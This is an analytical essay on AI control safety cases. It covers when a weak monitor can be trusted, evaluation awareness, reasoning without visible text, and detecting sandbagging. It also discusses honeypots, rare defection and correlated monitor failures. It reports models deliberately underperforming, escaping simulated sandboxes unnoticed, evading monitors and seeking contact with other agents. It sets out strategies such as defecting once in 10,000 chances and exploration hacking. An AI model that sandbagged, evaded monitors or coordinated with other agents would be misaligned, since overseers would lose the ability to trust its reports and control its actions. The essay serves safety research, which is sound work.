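Google has made part of this reasoning company policy. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the company's approach to misalignment risk exploratory. By April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) included a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Google watches for models that reach this level and responds if they do. A model below all the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm, which is an inability argument. Google can justify releasing a model that reaches the new level, or putting it to high-risk internal use, by showing either that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make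 its abilities dangerous. The second is a trustworthiness argument of the kind that Shlegeris, in 2023, did not think anyone could make reliably.

AISI, which tests leading models before their release, published the most recent results in December 2026 in a technical paper and a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The Chinese news site ifeng gives many of the figures in *AI has learned "mental arithmetic" and can dodge monitoring?* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

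The 96% figure shows that the model thinks about whether it is being evaluated, which is a precondition for gaming an evaluation, but not that it can tell when it is being evaluated. A model that raised the possibility in every conversation would score 100% even if it could not tell tests from ordinary use. To measure that ability, a developer would also need to know how often the same model raises the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it did so 90% of the time, the suspicion would be almost useless as a signal, whereas a rate of 5% would mean the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use rather well.

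AISI also tested stealth by telling models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach and do. A monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, ifeng reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by the code name Derwent. The monitor still caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated series of actions.

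Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of its runs, and the 45% figure excludes those runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (36% × 45%). The 45% figure is the right one for deciding whether to trust the model, because the inability argument concerns only what the model could do if it tried, while a refusal reflects what it is willing to do under the test conditions. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, which also suits a measurement of ability.

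Neither model is weak enough to qualify as trusted, and no developer would expect a leading model to be. For a control safety case, it matters how capable a model can be and still fail such tests, because that limits how good a trusted monitor can be.

### Reasoning without visible text

Shlegeris's argument relied on models being poor at thinking without writing. AISI measured this skill with maths problems that models had to solve without showing their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to ifeng, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) found a similar result with a broader set of tasks. It estimates that the tasks Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning would probably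 take a person 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly as little as 8 minutes or as much as an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set.

Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra passed 7 minutes about a year early and may already have reached 30. It improved most on tasks with many steps that each depend on the one before, and a covert plan has the same structure.

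Solving a mathematics problem is still very different from scheming. The problem states its goal and contains all the facts needed to solve it, whereas a schemer would have to notice an opportunity and judge the risk of getting caught. But the results undermine the step from "this model has nothing suspicious in its written reasoning" to "this model has not reasoned about anything suspicious". A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing out its reasoning might also reason about something suspicious without writing it down.

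In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published by OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) study two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less informative. One is solving problems without written reasoning. The other is controllability, or how well the model can shape what its written reasoning reveals. These roughly correspond to the hidden and obfuscated forms of scheming reasoning, although the researchers study monitoring in general and call their measures of both abilities imperfect.

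They link silent reasoning to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)

Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without text, and some changes to the architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

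A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so a monitor that understands more will tend to be better at silent reasoning too. This makes it hard to build a capable monitor that can only reason out loud. Developers have more choice over the causes of controllability. A company could train its monitor mainly on human writing, with little reinforcement learning, and accept some loss of performance, though none of these studies tested whether this would keep a strong monitor trustworthy.

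Perplexity has also been falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the link to silent reasoning holds, the ability that Shlegeris hoped models would lack is now growing much faster than when he wrote. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the link and calls on all the leading labs to publish both measures side by side. It also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can take more steps of calculation before it writes anything.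 Such a design could weaken the case for trusting a model even if perplexity stayed the same.

To test the obfuscated form, AISI told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. ifeng reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the test doesn't measure how often they do this unprompted. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI's agents also write noticeably less when told that a monitor is watching.

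Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". These trends don't make an old model more capable, so a developer who established in 2024 that a small model could not scheme can still use it as a monitor, provided that the tests were sound. But the models it has to monitor keep improving, so it falls further behind them.

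### The price of a weak monitor

The trusted monitor in the data-poisoning example often missed subtle sabotage by a more capable agent, and the gap in ability can now be much larger. If the threshold lies near GPT-4, a developer who strictly follows Shlegeris's rule in late 2026 has to check the work of a system like GPT-6 Astra with a model no more capable than the best models of 2023.

A weak monitor can partly compensate for its weakness by reasoning for longer about each case. But longer reasoning may also give it abilities it lacks when it answers immediately, so the developer would need to repeat the scheming tests with as much reasoning as the monitor will be allowed in deployment.

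In practice, developers have mostly used frontier models as monitors instead of weaker ones. AISI says that one frontier agent typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning. Under Shlegeris's rule, such a monitor is untrusted, so the red team should control it too.

Some invented figures show what is at stake in the choice. Suppose an agent attacks, and that a monitor which sides with it lets every attack through. If *s* is the chance that the monitor sides with the agent and *m* is the share of attacks that an honest monitor of the same ability would miss, then the share that gets past is

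s + (1 − s) × m

| Monitor | Chance it sides with the agent (*s*) | Attacks missed if honest (*m*) | Attacks that get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, clearly fails the scheming tests | 0.1% | 30% | 30.1% |
| Middling, near the threshold | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Strong, passes the scheming tests | 15% | 3% | 17.6% |

On these numbers, the weak monitor is the most trustworthy but lets through the most attacks. The strong monitor misses few attacks through incompetence, but the risk of betrayal makes it a worse choice than the middling one. A developer who insisted on near-certainty about loyalty would choose the weak monitor and let through more than twice as many attacks as necessary.

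A developer can measure *m* by running test attacks but cannot reliably measure *s* for a model that is able to scheme. If the strong monitor's true chance of betrayal were 5%, it would let through only 7.9% of attacks, the fewest of the three. Shlegeris's rule avoids guessing by allowing only models for which *s* is close to zero. That made more sense when weak models were not far behind strong ones. As the gap grows, the rule sacrifices more detection ability, which gives developers more reason to look for other evidence of loyalty, such as how a model behaves on the one task it has to do.

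Shlegeris warns in the essay that untrusted models might always be clever enough to get around anything built from trusted ones. He also says the distinction between trusted and untrusted models would become obsolete if researchers found a way to establish that a model is loyal without relying on its weakness.

### Weak models that someone has tampered with

Even with perfect evidence that a monitor is too weak to scheme, the inability argument rules out only betrayal that the monitor plans itself. An attacker who can alter the monitor's training data or weights could train it to approve anything that contains a certain signal. The monitor would not need goals, plans or any awareness of its situation, because approving would be a learned response to the signal. It would still fail every test of the ability to scheme, and it would probably do its job well on ordinary test cases, since none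 of them would contain the signal.

Clymer defines a trusted model as one that behaves in deployment as it did in the evaluation, which excludes a monitor that someone has interfered with to change its behavior. A definition based only on the inability to scheme would still count that monitor as trusted, so a developer who relies on a model's weakness must also show that nobody has interfered with it.

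The attacker could be an employee, an outside intruder, or the agent itself. A developer that already uses an agent to build datasets, as in the data-poisoning example, might well use it to build the monitor's training data. The developer would then be certifying the monitor as too weak to scheme after training it on data from a model that is capable of scheming. The safety case would have to include evidence about where the data came from, which models produced or filtered it, and who checked it, alongside the test scores.

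A control argument already depends on protecting the agent's weights from theft. A weak monitor's weights need protection too, but more from alteration than from theft, because a stolen copy would be of little use, while an altered monitor could let the agent's harmful actions go undetected. Google's framework includes security measures against both unauthorised modification and removal of weights, but it describes the level of security as depending on a model's capabilities. If a company protected its models strictly in proportion to their capabilities, the trusted monitor would be among the least protected, although the safety case may depend on it more than on any other model.

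A developer also has to show that the model in use is the one it tested. Companies fine-tune monitors to recognise new attacks, and each round of training uses new data and may add capabilities. Google's framework partly addresses this by providing for checks on whether a new version has gained meaningful capabilities, which the company may also apply to models behind the frontier. A control safety case would need such a check after every update to a trusted model. It would also need a record of who was able to change the model between testing and deployment, because a capability check would not reveal a behaviour that someone had planted.

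## Whether a low test score can be believed

A developer who trusts a monitor because it failed the tests of scheming reasoning has to know that it could not have done better. The model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, or the testers may have fallen short at elicitation, the work of bringing out everything a model can do.

Testers can fail to elicit a model's full ability even when the model has no bad intent. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Testers can often fix such problems with more effort and better prompts. Sandbagging is harder to fix because the model works against the testers, and a test of scheming is meant to find models that are able to sandbag it.

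Bayes' rule shows how much each problem matters:

P(can scheme | low score) = P(low score | can scheme) × P(can scheme) / P(low score)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is capable of scheming, and that an incapable model scores low 95% of the time. If poor elicitation gives a capable model a low score 5% of the time, a low score reduces the probability that the model is capable from 20% to 1.3%. If 30% of capable models would also sandbag successfully, a low score reduces it only to 8.1%. If all of them would, the probability after a low score is about 21%, so the test gives the developer no reassurance.

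### Three replies to sandbagging

Balesni and colleagues give developers three ways to argue that a model did not sandbag: the model is unable to sandbag, monitoring would have revealed it, or the testers prevented it.

The argument from inability is the simplest. To sandbag, a model has to work out that a high score would count against it and then decide to score low. A model incapable of even visible scheming reasoning can't do this, so a developer can believe its low scores on other tests, such as tests of hacking. But the argument is circular when applied to the test of scheming reasoning itself, because the developer would have to assume the model can't scheme in order to believe the score that is supposed to show it. Balesni and colleagues rule out this use in a footnote. The argument is therefore unavailable for trusted monitors on the test of scheming reasoning, which is the test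 that matters most for them.

The claim that a model is unable to sandbag is also getting harder to make elsewhere. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to hit a target score on a broad multiple-choice exam. Models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following were more prone to sandbagging. The models were following instructions, but the result is still evidence that they are able to sandbag.

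Monitoring means checking the model's reasoning during the test for any intention to underperform. According to Balesni and colleagues, reading the model's text is enough only if the model is incapable of obfuscated and hidden scheming reasoning. But the evidence that it is incapable would normally be low scores on tests for those two forms, so relying on monitoring is circular too. Probes on the model's internals might avoid this problem, though the paper's proposal for building them is explicitly speculative.

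Balesni and colleagues describe preventing sandbagging as an open research problem, with no agreement on what would be enough to stop a very capable model from doing it. They discuss two proposals: training the model on good answers before scoring it, and checking that scores rise smoothly from one model to the next.

### Training on half the tasks

In the data-poisoning example, the developer fine-tuned the model on a random half of the scheming tests and scored it on the other half. Because the split was random, the questions in the two halves did not differ systematically. To score low on the second half, a model that had learned to answer the first half well would have to change its behavior without any cue to do so.

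A model that really is weak can also do well on the training half by memorising the answers, but it will fail the questions it has not seen. That failure is the result a developer hopes for in a trusted monitor. The method works only if training is more likely to bring out an ability the model already has than to make it memorise answers, and developers have to show this by experiment.

Balesni and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method. The first is that the model cannot resist the training. A model might resist by gradient hacking, or manipulating its own training so that the updates do not bring out the ability. They note that this may be far beyond current systems. In their example, the developer tests for simpler abilities that gradient hacking would require and concludes that the model probably lacks them. A model could sandbag those tests too, so the assumption must rest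 partly on how difficult gradient hacking appears to be.

The second assumption is that the training answers come from a source at least as capable as the model would be if it tried. Answers from a model that is already sandbagging would teach poor performance. The assumption is easier to satisfy for a trusted monitor than for a frontier model, because people and stronger models can answer questions that a weak monitor might be pretending to find difficult. The stronger models are untrusted, though, so people would have to check their answers.

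The third is that the answers demonstrate a method that suits the model. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that can solve hard physics problems either with exact mathematics or by writing a simulation. If the training examples use only exact mathematics, the model will be less likely to try simulations. A model that was much better at simulations would then get a low score without sandbagging, because it would be using the method it was taught.

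The first assumption is harder to defend for tasks with many steps. In a multiple-choice test, the model gives one short answer to a question much like those it trained on. In a long task, each step continues from what the model has written so far, whereas the training examples contain text from another source. After a few steps, the model is in a situation that its training did not cover. If it can recognise its own writing, it could notice the change and return to sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues consider it an open question whether an advanced model could do this. The same problem affects any test in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, so it also affects a monitor that needs to reason about each case.

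### Smooth progress across model sizes

The other proposal is to test a series of models at regular intervals of general capability, measured for example by the computing power used to train them. If scores on a dangerous skill rise steadily and then level off or drop for a larger model, the developer has reason to investigate. When a design change makes a model much better than its training compute would predict, the developer should test extra models to fill the gap.

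This works only if the skill improves predictably with scale, the developer's formula for predicting it is accurate, and the models differ only in their size and the computing power used to train or run them. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, although that impression may come partly from how researchers score them.

A trend line fitted to older models can also be too low for a new one. If progress on a skill sped up as sharply as the fall in log-perplexity that Cotra and colleagues measured, a new model could hide much of its improvement and still score on the line. Checking a trusted monitor's score against the trend is most useful when the monitor belongs to an older series of similar models that the developer has already tested.

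### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Nobody knows what real models might be hiding, so researchers study models in which they have hidden an ability themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models for this purpose in 2024. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They used the password to measure how well the model could perform, then tried to recover that performance without the password.

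The main tests covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because short answers contain less information and are easier to memorise. Shlegeris's proposed quiz for scheming is also multiple-choice, so a developer using it would probably need several hundred questions for the training half alone.

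The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked models overtook that model but often stayed well below their real ability. In a toy experiment, very small models trained from scratch with a lock needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. A model that learned to hide an ability during its main training may be more like the models locked from the start.

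Reinforcement learning can replace examples when testers can recognise a good answer but cannot produce one. It was less reliable in the 2024 experiments, because a model has to give some good answers before training can reward them. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, explain why this gives a sandbagger an opening. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

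advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every attempt at a question fails, all the rewards are equal, so no attempt has an advantage and the model learns nothing about how to succeed. With *N* attempts and a chance *p* of success on each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If a model holds its success rate to one in 10,000 and makes 16 attempts per question, training would have a success to reward on only about one question in 600.

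Jang and colleagues trained a model to write faulty code whenever it saw a sign that a task was related to safety testing. Its code passed about 65% of checks without the sign and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning recovered the ability of a more weakly trained version but barely improved the most strongly trained one. Fine-tuning the strongly trained version on good solutions from a smaller model restored its performance after about 100 training steps.

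The researchers also found ways to detect these models. A monitor that read only their output could distinguish them from truly weak models, and adding a little random noise to their weights temporarily improved their scores. Jang and colleagues call the results encouraging but expected, because the models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to do so through narrow training. Some frontier models that had not been trained to sandbag also reasoned explicitly about holding back when given enough information about their training, but they acted on that reasoning less readily.

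Ryd and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the testers are less capable than the model in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes the design. A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers to questions in mathematics, science and programming. A blue team had ten verified answers and used two weaker models as supervisors. The red team knew in advance how the blue team would train the model.

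Fine-tuning on answers from the better supervisor recovered 85% to 94% of the model's performance. With the weaker supervisor, the figure for mathematics fell to 40%, which shows what happens when the second assumption fails. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, mostly because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99%, even with the weaker supervisor. The fine-tuning led the model to produce correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reward.

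Fine-tuning on the ten verified answers alone recovered 83% to 99%. This may be the most useful of these results for a developer checking a weak monitor, since ten reliable answers would be easy to get.

### Telling sandbaggers from weak models

In all these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit game that AISI ran in which the testers did not know this. A red team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers and three benign. One sandbagger underperformed on many tasks and the other only on hacking challenges. The red team also gave some of the models, including two benign ones, odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team. The blue team could compare each model with a small one that it knew to be benign.

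The blue team spent 160 hours on the first phase, in which it could not train the models, and classified one of the five correctly. It was suspicious of all three benign models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed" was Cedar, the broad sandbagger. In the second phase, it had 80 hours and could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. It identified Cedar as a sandbagger and one benign model as benign, but it no longer suspected the narrow sandbagger, which it had correctly suspected in the first phase.

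| Method | Where models were sandbagging | Where they were not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious from the broad sandbagger, some odd failures from the narrow one | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | The broad sandbagger improved less than some benign models | Gains that the blue team could not tell from sandbagging |
| Probes for deception | High scores for the broad sandbagger, no help with the narrow one | Harmless habits set the probes off |
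| Adding noise to the weights | Best scores about 9% above the starting score on average | About 4% above |
| Training on one correct example of the same task | Full performance recovered from both | Gains of about 10 percentage points in some cases, and more at noughts and crosses |
| Training on an example of a different task | Worked on the broad sandbagger only | A gain of 10 points for the model known to be benign |
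| Training models not to refuse requests | No improvement | No improvement |

After the game, when they knew the answers, the researchers tried adding noise. They also trained the narrow sandbagger on a correct hacking example, which the blue team had run out of time to do. The model's score rose by about 35 points, although it had been hiding only 13 points. Training can therefore teach a model something new as well as reveal what it already knew.

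The most instructive false alarm involved a copy of the small benign model. The red team had added layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was. The blue team expected better performance from a model of that size and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, though this figure is probably exaggerated because the rules rewarded confident answers. The smooth-progress check could go wrong in the same way if a developer misjudged how capable a model ought to be.

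The game's results were poor for detecting sandbagging but better for assigning trust, because a developer can assign trust without knowing why a score was low. The developer can train a copy of the candidate monitor on correct answers and score the copy. If the copy still fails, the original is probably weak. If it passes, the developer treats the original as untrusted, whether the original was sandbagging, its prompts were poor, or the copy learned the skill during the training. If a benign model improves, a developer trying to detect sandbagging gets a false alarm, but one choosing a monitor loses at most a usable candidate. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend that developers focus for now on removing possible sandbagging by training on the same kind of task.

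The success of that training is still limited evidence. AISI's two games, including a practice round, involved ten models and one blue team. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. The rules also did not let the red team train its models against probes. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found with small models that a detector can catch one version of a sandbagger and miss the next, and that probes flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models.

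### Models that recognise tests

A model that sandbags only in tests must be able to distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability in 12 models by showing each one 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asking questions such as whether the conversation came from an evaluation. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

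The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Those models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are older than the current frontier. The lower scores matter more for trusted monitors. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 0.76, and the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internals of all six models it examined, with a score above 0.7 for each. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is too weak to recognise a test just because it is well behind the frontier.

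Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They acknowledge that this assumes honest answers. A sandbagging model could pretend not to recognise tests, so a low score on this benchmark needs the same support as a low score on a scheming test.

A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is also not good evidence that it is unaware of the test. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs of some scheming tests. Models without a written reasoning stage mentioned evaluations less than 1% of the time, but they did not obviously behave as though they were unaware of being tested.

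The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. Another cited study found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model can be good at recognising tests without acting on it, so recognition alone does not show that a low score is false.

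Imperfect recognition could also give a sandbagger away. Suppose a model can answer 90% of the questions in a four-option quiz, guesses whenever it recognises a test question, and recognises 80% of them. Its expected score is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 25% = 38%

A model that guessed on every question would average 25%, and on 100 questions a score of 38% would be three standard errors above that. A developer who set the pass mark at 50% would still call the model weak, but one who asked why it beat guessing might catch it underperforming deliberately. This check only works if the model decides separately on each question whether to guess. If one clue reveals the purpose of the whole quiz, the model can guess on every question.

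Recognition is more dangerous when it undermines the training meant to prevent sandbagging. Ryd and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model that could tell training from deployment. With the weaker supervisor, the share of performance recovered fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science, according to The Decoder. The model could answer correctly during training, leaving nothing to correct, and then go back to sandbagging afterwards.

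Ryd and colleagues wanted the model to work well in deployment, so they needed training to look like deployment. A developer who only wants to measure a monitor's ability has an easier job. The model may know that both halves of the quiz are a test, as long as it can't tell the half that trains it from the half that scores it. The developer therefore has to keep the instructions, format and room for written reasoning the same in both. This is simple for a multiple-choice quiz but much harder for a long task, where the model's earlier steps may reveal that training has ended.

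## Trusting a model for one task on the strength of its behaviour

A monitor that fails tests of its ability to scheme can be trusted in every setting, because it could not scheme in any of them. Frontier models pass those tests, so a developer who wants to use one as a monitor needs different evidence. The developer can study how the model behaves as a monitor and trust it only for that task.

Companies may end up trusting models this way whether or not they plan to, because they have reasons to avoid sorting their models into trusted and untrusted ones. Convincing tests take a lot of skilled staff time, and the leading companies now release new models for version changes as small as 0.1. They have already cut back their capability tests to keep up. After Claude reached the top score on several tests meant to rule out dangerous abilities, Anthropic interviewed some of its employees to assess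 Claude's ability to do AI research. Tests of trustworthiness could become just as imprecise.

A company also looks bad if it announces that it can't trust its own model, and its staff may honestly disagree about whether it can. They will probably come to doubt the newest model gradually, without agreeing on which older ones they would rely on.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A control safety case also depends on which models may do the monitoring, which this rule does not specify.

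### A monitor trusted only to monitor

In practice, trusting a model in some setting means having tested it enough to predict the behaviour that matters there. Labelling a model as trusted in general is hard to justify because the label covers every setting. Proposals for using untrusted models as monitors usually include a narrower test. The developer slips staged attacks, called honeypots, into the monitor's work, withholds details that might help it tell them from real attacks, and counts how many it flags. A monitor that passes remains untrusted in general, but the developer has grounds for trusting it to monitor. An internal engineering team can build and run honeypots without first settling whether the model is loyal.

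A narrow task also leaves the model fewer ways to do harm. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model with superhuman persuasion skills, which it could not use if it were deployed only as a classifier that cannot write free text. A monitor that only produces a suspicion score can still let a harmful action through or overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, but it can do little else.

Nor is a weak monitor necessarily cheaper. Claude Opus 4.5 costs less to run than the older Opus 4, and is faster.

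OpenAI appears to have taken this route. In early 2026 it seems to have used GPT-5.4, about the best model it had, to monitor coding agents inside the company, so one copy of a frontier model was checking the work of others. OpenAI confirms that it monitored its internal coding agents and long-running sessions, but does not name the monitor. It says this monitoring did not cover all training runs and other uses that involved tools.

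In the newer system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI does not describe any test of whether the investigators are honest, which a control safety case would need if the investigators were capable of scheming.

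### How a schemer could pass

Honeypots are the obvious way to get that evidence, but Balesni and colleagues list three reasons why a scheming model might behave well in one. It may doubt that the opportunity is real. It may think the opportunity is real but too risky to take. Or it may take good opportunities so rarely that a test of ordinary length is unlikely to catch it.

More realistic honeypots are harder to recognise as tests, which addresses only the first reason. The second applies even to a model that is completely fooled, since it might be waiting for a better chance, such as a sign that other AI systems will cooperate. Balesni and colleagues therefore think a developer must also monitor the model for signs that it is faking good behaviour. This monitoring has the same limits as monitoring for sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could underperform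 in evaluations undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

The risk of being caught probably deters a monitor less than an agent, because a monitor that lets an attack through may simply have made a mistake, whereas an agent caught attacking has no good explanation. A disloyal monitor should therefore find more opportunities worth taking, including the staged ones in honeypots, which makes honeypots a better test of monitors than of agents. But deliberate misses are hard to distinguish from honest mistakes. If an honest monitor misses 3% of attacks, it will miss about 30 in 1,000 honeypots, give or take five, so a handful of deliberate misses would not stand out.

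All three reasons also depend on the model already intending to misbehave. A model might instead cooperate sincerely until it met an unusually good opportunity to misbehave, and before then it would have no deceptive plan for a probe to find. A honeypot would expose it only if the staged opportunity were as attractive as the real one.

### Defecting once in 10,000 chances

A model that misbehaved at random in one in 1,000 opportunities would pass 500 honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) more often than not. Balesni and colleagues suggest a rate of one in 10,000. A model with that rate would pass 1,000 honeypots about 90% of the time (0.9999 to the power 1,000) and defect about 100 times in a million real opportunities. The table shows how much a developer learns from 1,000 honeypots without a failure. Each row starts from an invented 10% probability that the model is the kind of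 schemer described there, and assumes that a loyal model never fails.

| How often the schemer defects | Chance that it passes 1,000 honeypots | Suspicion after it passes | Honeypots needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Almost zero | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9.1% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9.9% | About 300,000 |

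A thousand honeypots are thus very good evidence against a reckless schemer and almost none against a patient one.

*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) tested whether models can keep to such a low rate. Researchers repeatedly offered models a choice between an ordinary action and an easily detected one, and told them how often to choose the second. Frontier models managed surprisingly low rates when they had an outside source of randomness. Without one, some still succeeded, but others chose the detectable action too often or stopped choosing it altogether. Larger and newer models did better. The experiment weakens the argument that models can't carry out this strategy, but it doesn't show whether a model would adopt it by itself, because the researchers chose the rates.

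However, rare defection is much less dangerous in a monitor than in an agent. Suppose an agent attacks in one of every 10,000 actions, and the monitor deliberately ignores one action in 10,000. If these events are independent, a million actions would include about 100 attacks, and the chance that the monitor deliberately ignored any of them would be about 1%. Honest mistakes would matter far more, since a monitor that missed 3% of attacks would let about three through. But if the monitor defected on the same actions as the agent, all 100 attacks would get past it, so the monitor's rate of defection matters less than whether its failures coincide with the agent's attacks.

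### Failures that coincide

Engineers protect a system from rare faults by adding spare parts. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a car with an independent brake on each wheel, which can still stop if one brake fails. A developer can similarly arrange an agent and several monitors so that no single failure causes a catastrophe. Each model may fail occasionally, as long as the failures are uncorrelated, meaning that one failure doesn't make the others more likely.

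If two monitors each miss a share *p* of attacks, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second monitor adds nothing.

Uncorrelated failures also give some warning, because a developer who expands a deployment gradually can see them become more frequent and step in before they begin to coincide. Correlated failures can come without warning, as when models behave well for months and then all defect at once. Clymer and colleagues recommend listing the possible causes of correlation and arguing against each. Their own list, which they say is probably incomplete, follows.

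| Cause | What happens | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar mistakes | Monitors trained on similar data overlook the same things | Different training data, and tests showing that their errors differ |
| A successful attack strategy | The agent finds an approach that gets past every monitor | A control evaluation |
| A jailbreak | One input makes the agent misbehave and also disables the monitors | Limits on users' repeated attempts, and evidence that jailbreaks for other models do not work on these |
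| A planted trigger | Someone has trained the models to misbehave when they see a certain signal | Filtered training data and strong internal security |
| Faked good behaviour | The models wait for a moment when they can defect together | Evidence that the models are not faking |

The last row is the hardest because it requires the evidence that the honeypots were supposed to supply. Clymer and colleagues are also wary of having a monitor watch a single agent, because the two share so many inputs. A monitor has to read what the agent produces, so the agent always has some way of influencing the monitor.

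There is a little evidence on whether models seek each other out. OpenAI examined reasoning from difficult hacking exercises and found that GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents, and about contacting them, in 43% of a sample of runs. GPT-6 Astra considered similar possibilities in under 4% and arguably attempted contact in 0.2%. In another test, a simulated message board contained improper instructions. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none, although Astra interacted with the board in 27%. These figures are encouraging about Astra, the newer model, but OpenAI says they do not cover communication between agents that work for the same user in the same system. OpenAI has seen its agents communicate this way in internal testing, and such communication is the closer parallel to a monitor and its agent.

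### What a common origin does to independence

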